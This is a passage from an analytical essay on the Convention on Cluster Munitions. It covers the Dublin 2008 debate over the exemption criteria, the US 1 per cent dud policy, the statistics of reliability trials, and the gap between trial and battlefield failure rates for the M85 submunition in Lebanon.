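MacKay held open meetings, attended by the ICRC and campaigners, and cross-examined anyone who proposed an exclusion. Colin King, a former British Army explosives specialist, gave technical advice. Shortly before the conference, MacKay told Borrie that he also planned to question states that wanted no exclusions. He would ask them about a weapon with given features, "Can you point to problems that have arisen from this weapon?" He invited these states to discuss what an exclusion might look like without accepting that there should be one. Their continued discussions turned the hypothetical exclusion into a draft.

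The Coalition's negotiators faced a similar choice. Richard Moyes, who later wrote *Target profiles*, led for them on definitions. He argued that cluster munitions are distinctive because they spread explosive force across an area, which left room for weapons like SMArt but for nothing else under discussion. The negotiators would have preferred no paragraph (c), but thought that if they refused to discuss it, the states with weapons to protect would write it without them. Many of their own campaigners were furious that the negotiators seemed to be helping to draft an exception when a banner in the campaign's headquarters read "NO exceptions".

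MacKay handed over his text on 22 May. It already required a weapon to have every feature on the list, which by itself ruled out the M85, the M73 and nearly every other submunition then in service with the states at the conference. It contained no weight criterion. Norway had proposed one and nobody had openly opposed it, but MacKay felt that some delegations did not understand what it was for. The rest of the list also changed in the following week.

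| Feature | MacKay's draft, 22 May | Final text | Where the change came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Fewer than 10 submunitions | Fewer than ten explosive submunitions | Germany asked for "explosive" |
| Weight | None | More than 4 kg each | Norway and France, with ICRC support |
| Target | "Point target within a pre-defined area" | "Single target object" | Consultations led by the Irish officer Jim Burke |
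| Self-destruction | Electronic | Electronic | No change, despite objections to "electronic" |
| Self-deactivation | Electronic fuse | Electronic feature | Burke's work on the treaty's other definitions |

Before this draft, some of the Like-minded had suggested in Vienna that a low limit on the number of submunitions should be enough to exempt a weapon. In Dublin the limit became one of several conditions, which made the exemption much harder to qualify for.

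### The debate of 26 May

The whole conference debated paragraph (c) on the second Monday. The official account is *Summary Record of Eleventh Session of the Committee of the Whole* (Diplomatic Conference for the Adoption of a Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2008). The campaigners' account, the Cluster Munition Coalition's *Dublin Conference Update* (2008), sorts the speakers into three groups. Eight states, including Australia, Canada, France, Germany and Norway, supported MacKay's draft. Denmark, Finland, Japan, Slovakia and Spain found it too strict. Around 20 states wanted to delete the paragraph.

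Costa Rica, Mexico, Uruguay and Lebanon were among the states that formally proposed deleting the exemption, and Guatemala, Honduras, Zambia and Nigeria also spoke in favour of deletion. Few of them made it a condition for joining the treaty. Lebanon said that deletion was not a "red line", but that any exemption had to meet the highest humanitarian standards. Uruguay, Nigeria and Guatemala were ready to keep negotiating.

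Spain criticized the criteria in the most detail. It called the limit on numbers arbitrary and said that the draft favoured one technology over others. It argued that whether a weapon was safe should depend on its effects in a defined area. Slovakia also objected to the limit on numbers, and asked why only electronic mechanisms should count. It said that states should look at overall reliability, because a munition could meet every criterion and still fail.

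These points were reasonable, though the states that raised them had an interest in the outcome. The draft banned the MAT-120, a Spanish-made mortar-fired cluster munition whose submunitions had electronic self-deactivation, and Slovakia's submunition, which had a mechanical self-destruct device. Slovakia's alternative would also have revived the test of overall reliability, which the M85 study had just discredited. But the limit of ten is still arbitrary, even though the objection came from a manufacturing country.

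Austria, which had no such weapon to defend at the conference, agreed that the approach was wrong. It objected to abstract criteria for future weapons whose effects nobody yet knew. It wanted wording based on effects and a requirement that states report new weapons and their effects. Malta backed the reporting requirement but also liked the weight criterion.

Several states asked for proof. Venezuela said there was no evidence that meeting all the criteria would prevent a munition from being indiscriminate. Laos was prepared to wait for more specific evidence that the exempted weapons would not cause unacceptable harm. Jamaica supported Laos and doubted that any cluster munition caused "acceptable" harm. The Democratic Republic of Congo would accept technical criteria only if someone could show that they ruled out unacceptable harm.

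On the other side, Norway presented weight as one of several conditions, all of which a weapon would have to meet, and said it would prohibit most of the cluster munitions that cause unacceptable harm. France said weight would keep the exemptions few and well defined. Without naming APACHE, it also warned that the draft might ban weapons that, "due to their intrinsic nature", did not deserve a ban. The ICRC called the cumulative approach essential. It said a weight criterion would "future-proof" the treaty and supported it as an extra safeguard, because states might otherwise get round the limit on numbers.

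Finland and Benin feared that fixed technical criteria would become obsolete as weapons developed. Finland was worried about banning too much, whereas the ICRC was worried about permitting too much. Both can be right. A minimum weight stops a manufacturer from shrinking a dangerous submunition to fit the rules, but it also bans a future 2 kg submunition that works better than anything now exempt.

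Australia defended the exemption by arguing that states could abolish weapons but not targets, and that too broad a ban might push them to develop something more harmful to civilians. Borrie has little patience with this kind of argument, which defenders of many weapons have used over the decades. The laws of war still apply to whatever an army uses instead, but that does not settle whether two sensor-fuzed submunitions or a barrage of ordinary shells would put more civilians in danger.

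The two accounts of the debate conflict in places. In the official record, Mexico doubted the weight criterion, but the Coalition lists Mexico among those open to it. The official record also says Japan asked for stronger wording on self-destruction and self-deactivation, while the Coalition says Japan thought a mechanical self-destruct device was good enough. The official record is a summary and the Coalition was a party to the argument, so neither settles what these two delegations said.

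### Four kilograms

Norway circulated a paper that afternoon explaining its proposal for a minimum weight, and the paper helped bring weight into the text. The figure was still undecided. Norway had asked for 5 kg, while Australia argued for 3 kg.

The difference mattered to Textron, whose Skeet weighs 3.4 kg and which had been briefing researchers and campaigners on why its weapon should not count as a cluster munition. Borrie writes that Australia's figure would have exempted the weapon. That cannot be right for the complete CBU-105, because its 40 Skeets exceed the limit on numbers whatever they weigh. But a single BLU-108 canister, which holds only four Skeets, would have met both that limit and a 3 kg minimum weight.

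O'Ceallaigh and his Irish colleagues chose a threshold of 4 kg, halfway between the two proposals, in the early hours of 28 May. They were meeting to settle the issues left open after a day of bilateral talks. No study of injuries or duds singles out that number. Any threshold from 3.5 to just under 6 kg would have given the same result for the five weapons that Jenzen-Jones examined, so the precise choice had little effect on the weapons of the day, though it may have more on later ones.

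The paragraph's opening words also changed. MacKay's draft referred to features that minimise a munition's "area effect". Germany complained that this was unclear, since the aim was to ban munitions that attack an area and allow those that attack a single target. The final text refers to avoiding "indiscriminate area effects".

O'Ceallaigh presented the complete treaty on the morning of 28 May as a package that delegations could not amend. He and Burke spent the lunch break defending it to the African and Latin American groups and came away unsure whether either would support it, but both did that afternoon. According to the conference's *Summary Record of Sixteenth Session of the Committee of the Whole* (2008), Zambia accepted the text for the African group "in a spirit of compromise". Jamaica still thought paragraph (c) should not be there, but accepted it partly because states could review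 it later. Honduras also had difficulty with the paragraph. Morocco hoped that future conferences would ban cluster munitions completely.

The tee-total states gained a lot from the package. The Like-minded had wanted a transition period during which they could keep using banned weapons, but nearly 60 interventions in a single session defeated the proposal. The treaty also set high standards for helping victims and clearing land. A country with duds in its fields could reasonably accept an exemption for a few expensive shells in return for these terms.

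### Can a proxy replace evidence of harm?

Number and weight are proxy criteria. Rae McGrath, who had founded the Mines Advisory Group and spoke for the charity Handicap International during the Oslo Process, objected that neither reduces the harms that cluster munitions cause. His point is hard to dispute for either criterion alone, because a 6 kg dud is no safer to find than a 600-gram one, and a cap of nine submunitions per munition does not stop an army from firing a hundred munitions.

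The best reply is that the single-target requirement, self-destruction and self-deactivation are there to reduce harm, while the limits on number and weight make it difficult to meet those requirements on paper with a weapon that is still, in effect, an ordinary cluster munition. The French Ogre shell, for example, carries 63 submunitions of 244 grams each. A manufacturer could get around a limit on number alone by putting nine such submunitions in a smaller shell and selling more shells, and around a minimum weight alone by loading a large bomb with dozens of heavy ones. Under both rules, a weapon can carry no more than nine submunitions, each more than 16 times as heavy as the Ogre's.

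Proxies are also easy to check, since an inspector can weigh a submunition in peacetime. Britain warned in the debate that letting each state decide which of its own weapons were prohibited would cause practical problems. The case of the M85 supports this warning. Governments had defended the weapon, in good faith or bad, by citing low failure rates, and it took a field study after a war to show that the rates were higher.

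In Dublin, supporters of an effects test did not address another of its drawbacks. Evidence of how a weapon harms civilians mostly comes from places where it has already harmed them, so a treaty that required such evidence before restricting each new design would not protect the first people hurt.

This reply justifies the criteria on number and weight, but it makes the exemption depend entirely on the other three, for which the demand for proof was more compelling. Sensor-fuzed munitions had hardly any combat record in 2008, so the sceptics MacKay planned to ask about problems caused by such a weapon would have had little evidence to offer, as would anyone asked to show that it was safe. The conference accepted a description of the design for these munitions, although it had refused to accept good test results for the M85 without evidence from the field.

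Borrie defends the outcome, writing that the negotiating states were satisfied that weapons meeting the strict criteria would not cause the particular harm of cluster munitions. He rejects the charge that the exemption was a favour to industry, since members had to destroy almost all their other submunition weapons and could not count on BONUS or SMArt as full replacements. But among the states in Dublin, only France, Germany and Sweden were producing any of the exempted weapons, and France and Norway had worked on the weight criterion with particular weapons in mind. Their interest makes the states' satisfaction weak evidence of how the weapons would behave. It does not make the criterion a bad one, and the ICRC, which had no weapons to sell, also supported it.

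The Coalition found some comfort in the paragraph's opening words about avoiding indiscriminate effects. Its negotiators told their members that a weapon could meet all five criteria and still be illegal if it caused those effects in practice. A lawyer could argue this, but the more natural reading is that the opening words explain why the five criteria are there and don't add a sixth. The treaty also does not assign anyone to find out what effects an exempted weapon has.

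The proxies are therefore more convincing as a way to decide what to ban than as proof that the remaining weapons are safe. Several delegations in Dublin suggested ways to fill this gap. According to the Cluster Munition Coalition, Lebanon wanted annual reports on stockpiles and a review of the exempted weapons at annual meetings. The ICRC thought it wise to commit states to reviewing and reporting on the weapons' accuracy. Together with Austria's reporting duty, these measures would have let states adopt checkable criteria immediately and correct them as evidence emerged. O'Ceallaigh's team left the review measures out of the final text.

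### Review and membership since 2008

Members could still revisit the exemption through the treaty's general procedures. Canada had reminded the conference that members could amend the Convention by a two-thirds majority and could discuss new weapons at their annual meetings and review conferences. When Austria accepted the package, it said that members could reconsider Article 2 at those meetings.

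The Convention entered into force on 1 August 2010. Its members have neither amended the five criteria nor set up a procedure for examining the exempted weapons. Either change would have taken one more paragraph in the draft at Dublin, but a state that wants one now has to persuade two-thirds of the members to reopen a compromise.

The Convention now has 112 states parties. Lithuania, which left in March 2025, had told the conference on 28 May 2008 that it would have liked a stronger text.

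## What reliability trials measure and how far they can be trusted

The United States, which had stayed out of the Oslo Process, set its own limit on duds in 2008. Under a policy that Defense Secretary Robert Gates signed that June, American forces could use cluster munitions after 2018 only if they left no more than 1 per cent unexploded ordnance. Inspecting a weapon can show whether it meets the Convention's design criteria but not how often it fails, so the American limit depends on the accuracy of the trials.

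In a reliability trial, a crew fires or drops munitions on a proving ground, searchers count the submunitions that have not exploded, and testers divide that count by the number released. The resulting failure rate depends on what the testers count as a failure, the conditions they choose, the age of the munitions and the size of the sample.

### What counts as a failure

In *New Cluster Bomb Policy Aims to Reduce Collateral Damage* (2008), the Pentagon told the public that 99 per cent of all submunitions would have to explode. The policy itself is less strict. As quoted by Human Rights Watch, it limits unexploded ordnance to 1 per cent "after arming", so a submunition that never arms does not count towards the limit, even if it is left on the ground with all its explosive inside.

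This matters for the CBU-105 because its Skeets cannot arm unless their canister spins and releases them properly. Suppose an air force drops 100 of these bombs, which hold 1,000 canisters and 4,000 Skeets. Fifty canisters fail and hit the ground with their 200 Skeets still attached. The other 3,800 Skeets arm, and 19 of them are duds. The failure rate after arming is 0.5 per cent, half the American limit, but 219 of the 4,000 Skeets, or 5.5 per cent, are lying unexploded on the ground.

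There is a reasonable case for leaving out the 200, because an unarmed Skeet is less likely to explode when someone moves it. Clearance experts who had handled the weapon's duds told Jenzen-Jones that these duds were "orders of magnitude safer" than those of other types. But a farmer who finds a Skeet cannot tell whether it armed, and a clearance team has to deal with all 219. Jenzen-Jones adds that armed groups can more easily collect and reuse duds that are safer to handle.

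The wording also makes the standard hard to breach, because Skeets that never armed do not count against the 1 per cent. Human Rights Watch found canisters in Yemen with Skeets still attached and concluded that the weapon appeared to fall short of the American standard. The canisters had plainly malfunctioned, but that does not show a breach if the Skeets never armed.

Weapons testers often report the share of submunitions that function. *Acquisition of the Sensor Fuzed Weapon* (1995), a Department of Defense Inspector General audit of the CBU-97 (the CBU-105 without its guided tail kit), defines reliability as the number of Skeets that function divided by the number available to function. The Air Force required at least 79 per cent and had demonstrated 83 per cent.

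About one Skeet in six did not function. The dud rate may be lower than 17 per cent, because some failures may leave no intact explosive behind, but this result does not show that it was anywhere near 1 per cent. The same bomb can have a failure rate of 17 per cent if every Skeet that did not function is counted, and below 1 per cent if only those that leave intact explosive are counted, so a reliability figure means little without its counting rule.

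### Results for SADARM and the CBU-97

The most candid public results come from the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), a Pentagon office that assesses weapons tests for Congress and the defence secretary. Its reports and the Inspector General's audit give these samples:

| Weapon and trial | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SADARM, 1994, about 15 km | 13 shells, 26 submunitions | 11 hits |
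| SADARM, spring 1996, 18 km | 9 shells, 18 submunitions | 8 hits |
| SADARM, July 1997, about 18 km | 11 shells | 4 released no submunitions |
| SADARM, 1998 reliability tests, 18 km | 15 shells, 25 submunitions scored | 11 worked (44%) |
| SADARM, August 1998 operational test, 19.4 km | 120 shells | Too few kills |
| CBU-97, first operational test, completed 1991 | 35 bombs | Passed for limited production |
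| CBU-97 upgrade, production checks, 2003–04 | 3 single-bomb tests | Met requirements |

None of these reports gives a dud rate. They do show how much the conditions of a trial can change its result.

SADARM submunitions had to work 80 per cent of the time at every range. In 1993, *Sense and Destroy Armor*, by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the shell was not ready for production because tests had not shown the required reliability. The manufacturer, Aerojet, later announced 79 per cent reliability after five days of technical tests at the Army's Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, according to Inside Defense. But DOT&E's 1998 assessment, *Sense and Destroy Armor (SADARM)*, puts reliability at 73 per cent at 15 km and 44 per cent at 18 km. The Army wanted the shell for destroying enemy artillery, which required firing at the longer ranges.

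The technical tests also gave the crews information they would not have in a war. Testers measured the wind over the target and used the measurements to aim the shells. In the operational test, soldiers had only weather readings taken near the guns, and wind in the target area blew some submunitions off course. DOT&E judged the weapon "not effective", though it had found no serious fault in the warhead.

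The 44 per cent figure also seems to leave out the two submunitions in a shell that never opened. Fifteen shells carry 30 submunitions, so the other 14 carried 28, which matches the 25 that DOT&E reports as scored plus the three awaiting more data. Counting the missing two as failures would lower the score to 11 in 27, or 41 per cent. The gap would be much wider in a trial like that of July 1997, when four of eleven shells failed to release any submunitions.

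The main gap in the CBU-97's testing was altitude. The Air Force wanted a bomb that worked from between 200 and 20,000 feet, but the Inspector General found that 93 per cent of the drops in the bomb's first two operational tests, counting drops still planned, were from 3,000 feet or lower. In the 1991 Gulf War, ground fire had forced many pilots to release their weapons from higher than ideal.

DOT&E's 1998 report, *Sensor Fuzed Weapon (SFW)*, describes bombs that opened too early in later high-altitude drops, probably because of the proximity fuze. Three years before that report, the Inspector General's audit had recorded no quality or production problems with the fuze. The early openings were within the fuze's stated reliability, so the bomb could malfunction even when every component met its specification.

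### Old stock and soft ground

When a weapon is new, testers can rarely fire old examples of it. The CBU-97 was required to last at least ten years in its container, but the Inspector General's table of demonstrated performance lists its shelf life as still to be determined. Outside the container, where vibration and repeated flights add to the wear, the requirement was one year and the Air Force had demonstrated three. Armies may keep munitions for decades, so the ones they eventually fire can be much older than any in the trial.

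Ground conditions matter most for ordinary submunitions. The GICHD notes that most of them need to hit a hard surface to explode, and that landing at the wrong angle can defeat the main fuze. A trial on firm, flat desert will therefore tend to give a lower failure rate than combat use over mud, snow or orchards. Sensor-fuzed submunitions depend less on the ground because they normally fire or destroy themselves in the air, but they rely more on sensors, batteries and electronics, which cold and age can impair.

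The American policy accounts for this, at least on paper, by applying its limit "across the range of intended operational environments". But realistic trials are expensive and can embarrass their funders. In DOT&E's *Annual Report FY 2002*, the office's director warned that cost and the risk of delay were leading programme managers to "skimp on testing". The director also complained that contractors too often treated their test data as proprietary, so even the government could not see all the results.

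### How many trials are enough

Suppose testers want to show that a submunition fails less than 1 per cent of the time. If the true rate is exactly 1 per cent, the chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure is 0.99ⁿ. This chance first drops below 5 per cent at n = 299, so the testers need 299 trials without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 per cent. If one submunition fails, they need 473 trials in total, and if two fail, 628.

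Even a good weapon can easily fail such a test. A submunition with a true failure rate of 0.5 per cent has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. If one does fail, the testers have to pay for more trials or accept less certainty.

Smaller samples can make a weapon look more reliable than the evidence warrants. In the qualification test of BONUS, all 25 submunitions either fired or destroyed themselves, leaving no duds, but that result is compatible with a true failure rate as high as 11 per cent. DOT&E's 2004 report, *Sensor Fuzed Weapon (SFW)*, presents the three single-bomb tests of the upgraded CBU-97 as confirmation that production weapons still met requirements. Those tests involved 120 Skeets, and even if all of them had exploded, the result would still have been compatible with a failure rate of 2.5 per cent.

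With a small sample, it is easier to show that a weapon is unreliable than that it is reliable. SADARM's 11 successes in 25 (44 per cent) put its true reliability between about 24 and 65 per cent, well below the required 80 per cent. The sample is too small for finer comparisons. DOT&E concluded that reliability at long range had fallen since July 1997, when an estimate from 37 submunitions put it at 51 per cent, but a drop from 51 to 44 per cent could easily be chance.

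The calculations above also assume that submunitions fail independently, but those that share a carrier do not. Eight CBU-97s contain 320 Skeets, which would be enough for the 299 trials if the Skeets failed independently. But if one bomb in 20 has a fault that ruins all its Skeets, there is a 66 per cent chance that none of the eight has it. In that case, the testers would report 320 successes for a weapon that loses 5 per cent of its Skeets.

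Ruling out such faults at the 1 per cent level would take 299 whole bombs. The Air Force planned to use 85 across all four phases of operational testing, at a cost of $85 million. At that price, 299 bombs would cost about $300 million and cover only one set of conditions. Testing new and old stock separately in desert, forest and snow would take six times as many. No air force is likely to pay for this, so a claim of less than 1 per cent for such a weapon has to rest partly on engineering judgement and component tests.

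### When safeguards fail together

Engineers can get very low calculated failure rates by combining fairly ordinary safeguards. If a self-destruction mechanism and a backup each fail 5 per cent of the time, and their failures are independent, both fail in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 of cases, which would leave 0.25 per cent of submunitions unexploded.

Now suppose that in 2 per cent of cases a common-cause failure, a single fault that disables several safeguards at once, knocks out both. In the other 98 per cent, each still fails 5 per cent of the time independently. The combined failure rate is

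0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0025 = 0.02245,

or about 2.2 per cent. That is nine times the first estimate and more than twice the American limit. A third mechanism, like the one Textron added to the Skeet, would cut the independent estimate to 0.0125 per cent, but with the shared fault the rate would only fall to 2.0 per cent. It would be better to spend the money on finding the shared fault.

The percentages are invented, but the trials contain real examples of shared faults. Four SADARM shells failed to open in July 1997, and three of them had the same incompatibility with an electronic fuze. Each failure trapped both submunitions and all their safety devices. In the CBU-105, if a canister never releases its four Skeets, their self-destruct timers never start.

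The Convention's combination of self-destruction and self-deactivation deals well with a flat battery, one common cause of failure, because the flat battery that stops the self-destruct mechanism also disables the fuze. Two self-destruct timers on the same battery would both stop. Safeguards that depend on different things, or respond to the same fault in opposite ways, protect better than extra copies of one device.

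Testing each safeguard separately will not reveal this kind of problem. A laboratory could test two mechanisms a thousand times each, correctly find that each fails 5 per cent of the time, and multiply the results to get a combined rate that is far too low. The Air Force's method for the CBU-97 was better in principle because it used a tree of conditional probabilities, in which the chance that a Skeet works depends on whether the canister worked, and so on back to the dispenser. But the method still requires measuring those probabilities in complete weapons under realistic conditions. It takes 149 such trials to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing, at least once, a fault that occurs 2 per cent of the time.

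### The 1 per cent rule since 2008

Campaigners attacked the American policy as soon as it appeared. The Cluster Munition Coalition's *U.S. Out of Step with Allies with Hollow "New" Cluster Bomb Policy* (2008) objected to ten more years of unrestricted use and to a standard based on a "claimed" failure rate. The second objection remains sound, because outsiders cannot check the failure rate without details of the trials.

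Congress turned the same limit into an export rule. The Defense Security Cooperation Agency's *Guidance on the Sale of Cluster Munitions*, instructions for the officials who manage American arms sales, quotes a 2010 spending law. The law forbids military aid, export licences and sales for cluster munitions if more than 1 per cent of their submunitions remain unexploded after arming. Buyers must also promise to use the weapons only against clearly defined military targets and not in areas where civilians normally live.

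According to 2011 guidance quoted by Human Rights Watch, only one cluster munition, the CBU-97B/CBU-105, met the reliability standard. American law therefore allowed the export of a weapon that the Convention bans, based on a failure rate that does not appear in DOT&E's published reports. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates bought the weapon, and its use in Yemen tested both conditions.

The limit on American forces never took effect. Gates had made it "unwaiverable" (Federation of American Scientists, 2017), but his successors could still replace it. On 30 November 2017, 13 months before the deadline, Deputy Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan ordered the services to keep their existing cluster munitions until they had "enhanced and more reliable munitions" to replace them, and he set no new deadline.

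The Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2019) describes the new policy as essentially a reversal of the 2008 one. Ryan Boone, an analyst quoted in the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments' *Pentagon Eases Restrictions on Cluster Munitions*, thought it mostly kept to the old policy because it retained the 1 per cent goal. Boone defended the change as a way to give the Army time to develop replacements. Both descriptions are accurate but incomplete, because the danger came from the old stock, which the new policy let forces keep using. Senator Patrick Leahy, quoted in the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *United States*, concluded that the Pentagon could not be relied on to keep its commitment.

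The 2017 policy also accepted modern techniques for disabling submunitions, which brought it closer to the Convention's reliance on design features. In July 2023, President Biden waived the export limit to send Ukraine older artillery shells whose dud rate the Pentagon put at no more than 2.35 per cent.

The Army wants its newer XM1208, a 155 mm shell with nine submunitions, to have a dud rate below 1 per cent. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, testers would have to fire at least 34 shells without a dud, and many more if one fault can disable all nine submunitions. They would also have to say whether they had counted the submunitions that never armed.

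## The M85 submunition in trials and in Lebanon

The best public comparison between trials and war concerns the M85, a small Israeli submunition with a self-destruct mechanism. In September 2006, Norwegian testers fired 9,408 of them and found 104 duds, a failure rate of 1.11 per cent. Israel had fired the same type into southern Lebanon that summer, and researchers who counted the duds at three strike sites there calculated failure rates of about 10 per cent. Both figures include every unexploded submunition, whether or not it had armed, so a difference in counting rules does not explain the gap.

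### A second chance to explode

Israel Military Industries (IMI) designed the M85 to avoid the duds that older American submunitions left. It weighs 292 grams, and a 155 mm shell carries either 49 or 63 of them, depending on the model. It has no sensor and explodes on whatever it hits, driving a jet of copper downwards through armour and throwing out steel fragments. It meets none of the five criteria for the Convention's exemption.

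*M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) describes how the fuze works. Each submunition is spinning when it leaves the shell. The spin throws a locking pin outwards, while a ribbon catches the air and unscrews the striker. This frees a slide, which carries the detonator into line beneath the striker and arms the submunition. The moving slide also lights a slow-burning pyrotechnic delay. On impact, the striker should hit the detonator. If that fails, the delay should set off the detonator 15 seconds after lighting, normally five to seven seconds after the submunition lands.

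This self-destruct mechanism depends heavily on the main fuze. It cannot work if arming stops partway or if the detonator they share is faulty. King and colleagues count at least 20 things that can go wrong before either mechanism is ready. The M85 also has no electronic self-deactivation, which would make an armed dud inert once its battery ran down.

### Why governments trusted it

IMI claimed a failure rate below 1 per cent. According to Norwegian People's Aid, a mine-clearance charity that employed Østern, test results of this kind persuaded many countries, including Norway, to buy the M85. The M85 offered governments under pressure over duds a way to keep cluster munitions.

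Norway announced in 2004 that it would accept no more than 1 per cent duds, whatever the munition, climate or terrain. As Borrie recounts, the Norwegian armed forces called their artillery submunitions "cargo ammunition" and maintained until 2006 that these were not cluster munitions. They had two types, one of which was the M85 under a German name. Together, these filled 53,000 shells, about 40 per cent of Norway's artillery ammunition.

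In Britain, the MP Martin Caton complained in a parliamentary motion that the government classed the M85 as a "smart" weapon and intended to keep it (Caton, 2007, *M85 Cluster Submunitions*). Official British figures for its reliability varied. In April 2003, a minister gave a "proven maximum" failure rate of 2 per cent, according to Hansard (2003), the parliamentary record. Two months later, Hansard recorded a reliability target of at least 95 per cent, which would allow up to 5 per cent to fail. British commanders in Iraq that spring had assumed a failure rate of 0.74 per cent.

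### The trials at Hjerkinn

Norway tested its M85s at Hjerkinn, a range in the mountains, and in 2005 helped the British Army test its own there. The published results follow.

| Trial | Submunitions fired | Duds | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, acceptance tests | Not given | Not given | 0.74% |
| Britain, 2005 | Not given | Not given | 2.3% |
| Norway, earlier tests | Not given | Not given | 2.04% |
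| Norway, 2006, lower propellant charge | 6,272 | 58 | 0.92% |
| Norway, 2006, higher propellant charge | 3,136 | 46 | 1.47% |
| Norway, 2006, total | 9,408 | 104 | 1.11% |

The British defence ministry combined its two results into an average of 1.9 per cent. This hides the useful finding that shells from service stock did about three times as badly as those in the acceptance tests.

The 2006 trial was the largest Norway had held for cluster munitions. Crews fired 192 shells from 17 and 21 km away onto a flat field of sand and gravel. Acoustic and optical sensors recorded the time and place of every explosion, so the testers could tell self-destruction from explosion on impact.

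The trial tested the self-destruct mechanism only 35 times. It set off 26 submunitions and failed in nine that had armed, a success rate of 74 per cent. With so few cases, the true rate could lie anywhere between about 57 and 88 per cent. Without self-destruction there would have been 130 duds instead of 104, a failure rate of 1.38 per cent. Of the 104 duds, 95 had never armed, so self-destruction could not work on them.

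Counting only armed duds would have given a failure rate of 0.1 per cent, a tenth of the American limit. Norwegian scientists then tested whether the unarmed duds were safe. They put 93 of them in cement mixers, one at a time, for up to 30 minutes to imitate rough handling and transport. Eighteen exploded, although the scientists had expected none to.

### Counting duds in southern Lebanon

There were already signs from Iraq that the M85 failed more often in war than in trials. British artillery had fired 2,098 shells there in 2003, containing 102,802 M85s. Knut Furunes, a Norwegian explosives expert who worked in the area, remembered finding two or three duds per shell and sometimes four, which implies a dud rate of 4 to 8 per cent. But this was one person's recollection, and clearance teams had not kept systematic records.

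Researchers were able to count duds more carefully in Lebanon. King and colleagues started with 107 locations where clearance teams had reported either the M85 or a near-identical Israeli submunition without a self-destruct mechanism. They confirmed 19 as M85 sites and studied six in detail. At four of the six, a specially trained team from Norwegian People's Aid searched the surface and the soil. The UN centre coordinating clearance chose the team's sites by the danger to residents, not by the number of duds.

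The team began at the reported strike point, searched a box of at least 50 by 50 metres, and continued until it was 50 metres past the last dud. It then searched the strike area with detectors to a depth of 20 cm, and photographed each dud and recorded its position. The researchers also counted duds that the Lebanese army had already removed and whose locations they could confirm, and one that had exploded and killed a goat.

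They could calculate a rate for three sites:

| Site | Duds | Shells that opened normally | Submunitions | Published failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBU 804 | 19 | At most 4 | 196 | At least 9.6% |
| CBU 805 | 17 | 3 | 147 | 11.5% |
| CBU 601 Alpha | 6 | 1 | 49 | 12.2% |

Together, that makes 42 duds from 392 submunitions, or 10.7 per cent.

These rates leave out shells that hit the ground unopened or opened too low. At CBU 601 Alpha, three such shells left another 43 duds. Including them raises the site's failure rate to 25 per cent. The exclusion makes sense in a study of the submunition's fuze, but the higher figure better reflects the danger to residents.

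The other three sites did not provide enough evidence to calculate a failure rate, so King and colleagues worked backwards from the number of duds. At one site, a film showed about 20 duds in an area 50 by 50 metres. At a failure rate of 1 per cent, about 40 shells would have had to land on the same spot to leave that many, and such a bombardment would have left obvious traces.

The choice of sites biases the measured failure rate upwards, because nobody reported places where every submunition had exploded, but this bias is too small to explain the result. If the true failure rate were 1 per cent, about 61 per cent of shells, each carrying 49 submunitions, would leave no duds (0.99⁴⁹ = 0.61). Surveying only the other 39 per cent would give an average failure rate of about 2.6 per cent, still far below 10 per cent.

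A more serious limitation is that the three rates come from only eight shells. King and colleagues were not trying to estimate an average for the whole war. At a seventh site, the Mines Advisory Group put the rate at only 1.5 to 3 per cent after limited clearance, though it expected a full search to find more duds.

### How many shells landed?

Israel did not release its firing records, so the researchers inferred the number of submunitions from empty shell casings, craters and the parts that fall away when a shell opens. All the base parts they found came from a long-range model. According to Human Rights Watch, this model carries 49 submunitions and the shorter-range one carries 63, so the count also depends on identifying the shell correctly.

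The calculation for CBU 804 is

failure rate = 19 duds ÷ (49 × number of shells).

The team found four base parts but only two empty casings. One base part may have belonged to a shell that released its submunitions outside the site. The rate changes with the number of shells as follows:

| Shells | Submunitions | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 147 | 12.9% |
| 4 | 196 | 9.7% |
| 5 | 245 | 7.8% |
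| 8 | 392 | 4.8% |
| 39 | 1,911 | 1.0% |

King and colleagues thought three shells more likely than four but used four in their calculation, which gives a lower failure rate. Even if they had missed four more shells, the rate would still be twice the worst trial result. For a rate of 1 per cent, they would have had to miss 35.

The estimate for CBU 601 Alpha is more sensitive to miscounting, since a single missed shell would halve it to 6.1 per cent. Missed duds would raise the rates. At CBU 804, the Lebanese army reported clearing three more duds that the researchers could not verify. Including them would raise the rate for four shells from 9.7 to 11.2 per cent.

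The evidence that the M85 failed several times more often in Lebanon than in the trials is therefore stronger than the evidence for a failure rate of exactly 10 per cent. Dullum's own first impression, after visiting Lebanon in late 2006, was that the rate was 5 to 10 per cent.

### Why the rates differed

Ground conditions are the most obvious explanation, but most of the ground at the three sites was hard or stony. Vegetation can cushion the impact, or catch the ribbons and leave submunitions hanging in trees. Norwegian testers planted spruce trees on the range in 1999 and saw no effect, but the olive trees of southern Lebanon caught many submunitions. King and colleagues still consider the conditions in Lebanon favourable overall, with good weather and professional gun crews under relatively little stress.

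Spin is another possible cause. A larger propellant charge makes the shell spin faster, which puts more force on the submunitions as they leave it. Submunitions can then scrape against each other and jam the slide that arms them. In Norway, the failure rate rose from 0.92 to 1.47 per cent with the larger charge, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. Israel has longer guns that can fire the shells at 930 metres per second, compared with 791 in the Norwegian trial, but King and colleagues did not know which charge the Israeli crews had used.

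The submunitions in Lebanon were also older. They dated from 1990, so they were 16 years old, while those in the Norwegian trial were eight or nine. King and colleagues doubt that the age difference mattered much, because the ammunition had been stored well, though they note that pyrotechnic parts age faster than others.

The condition of the duds suggests that age deserves more weight. Only nine of the 104 duds in the Norwegian trial had armed, compared with about half of the duds from normally opened shells in Lebanon. Unarmed duds were therefore about five times as common in Lebanon as in the trial (roughly 5 per cent of all submunitions instead of 1), while armed duds were about 50 times as common (5 per cent instead of 0.1).

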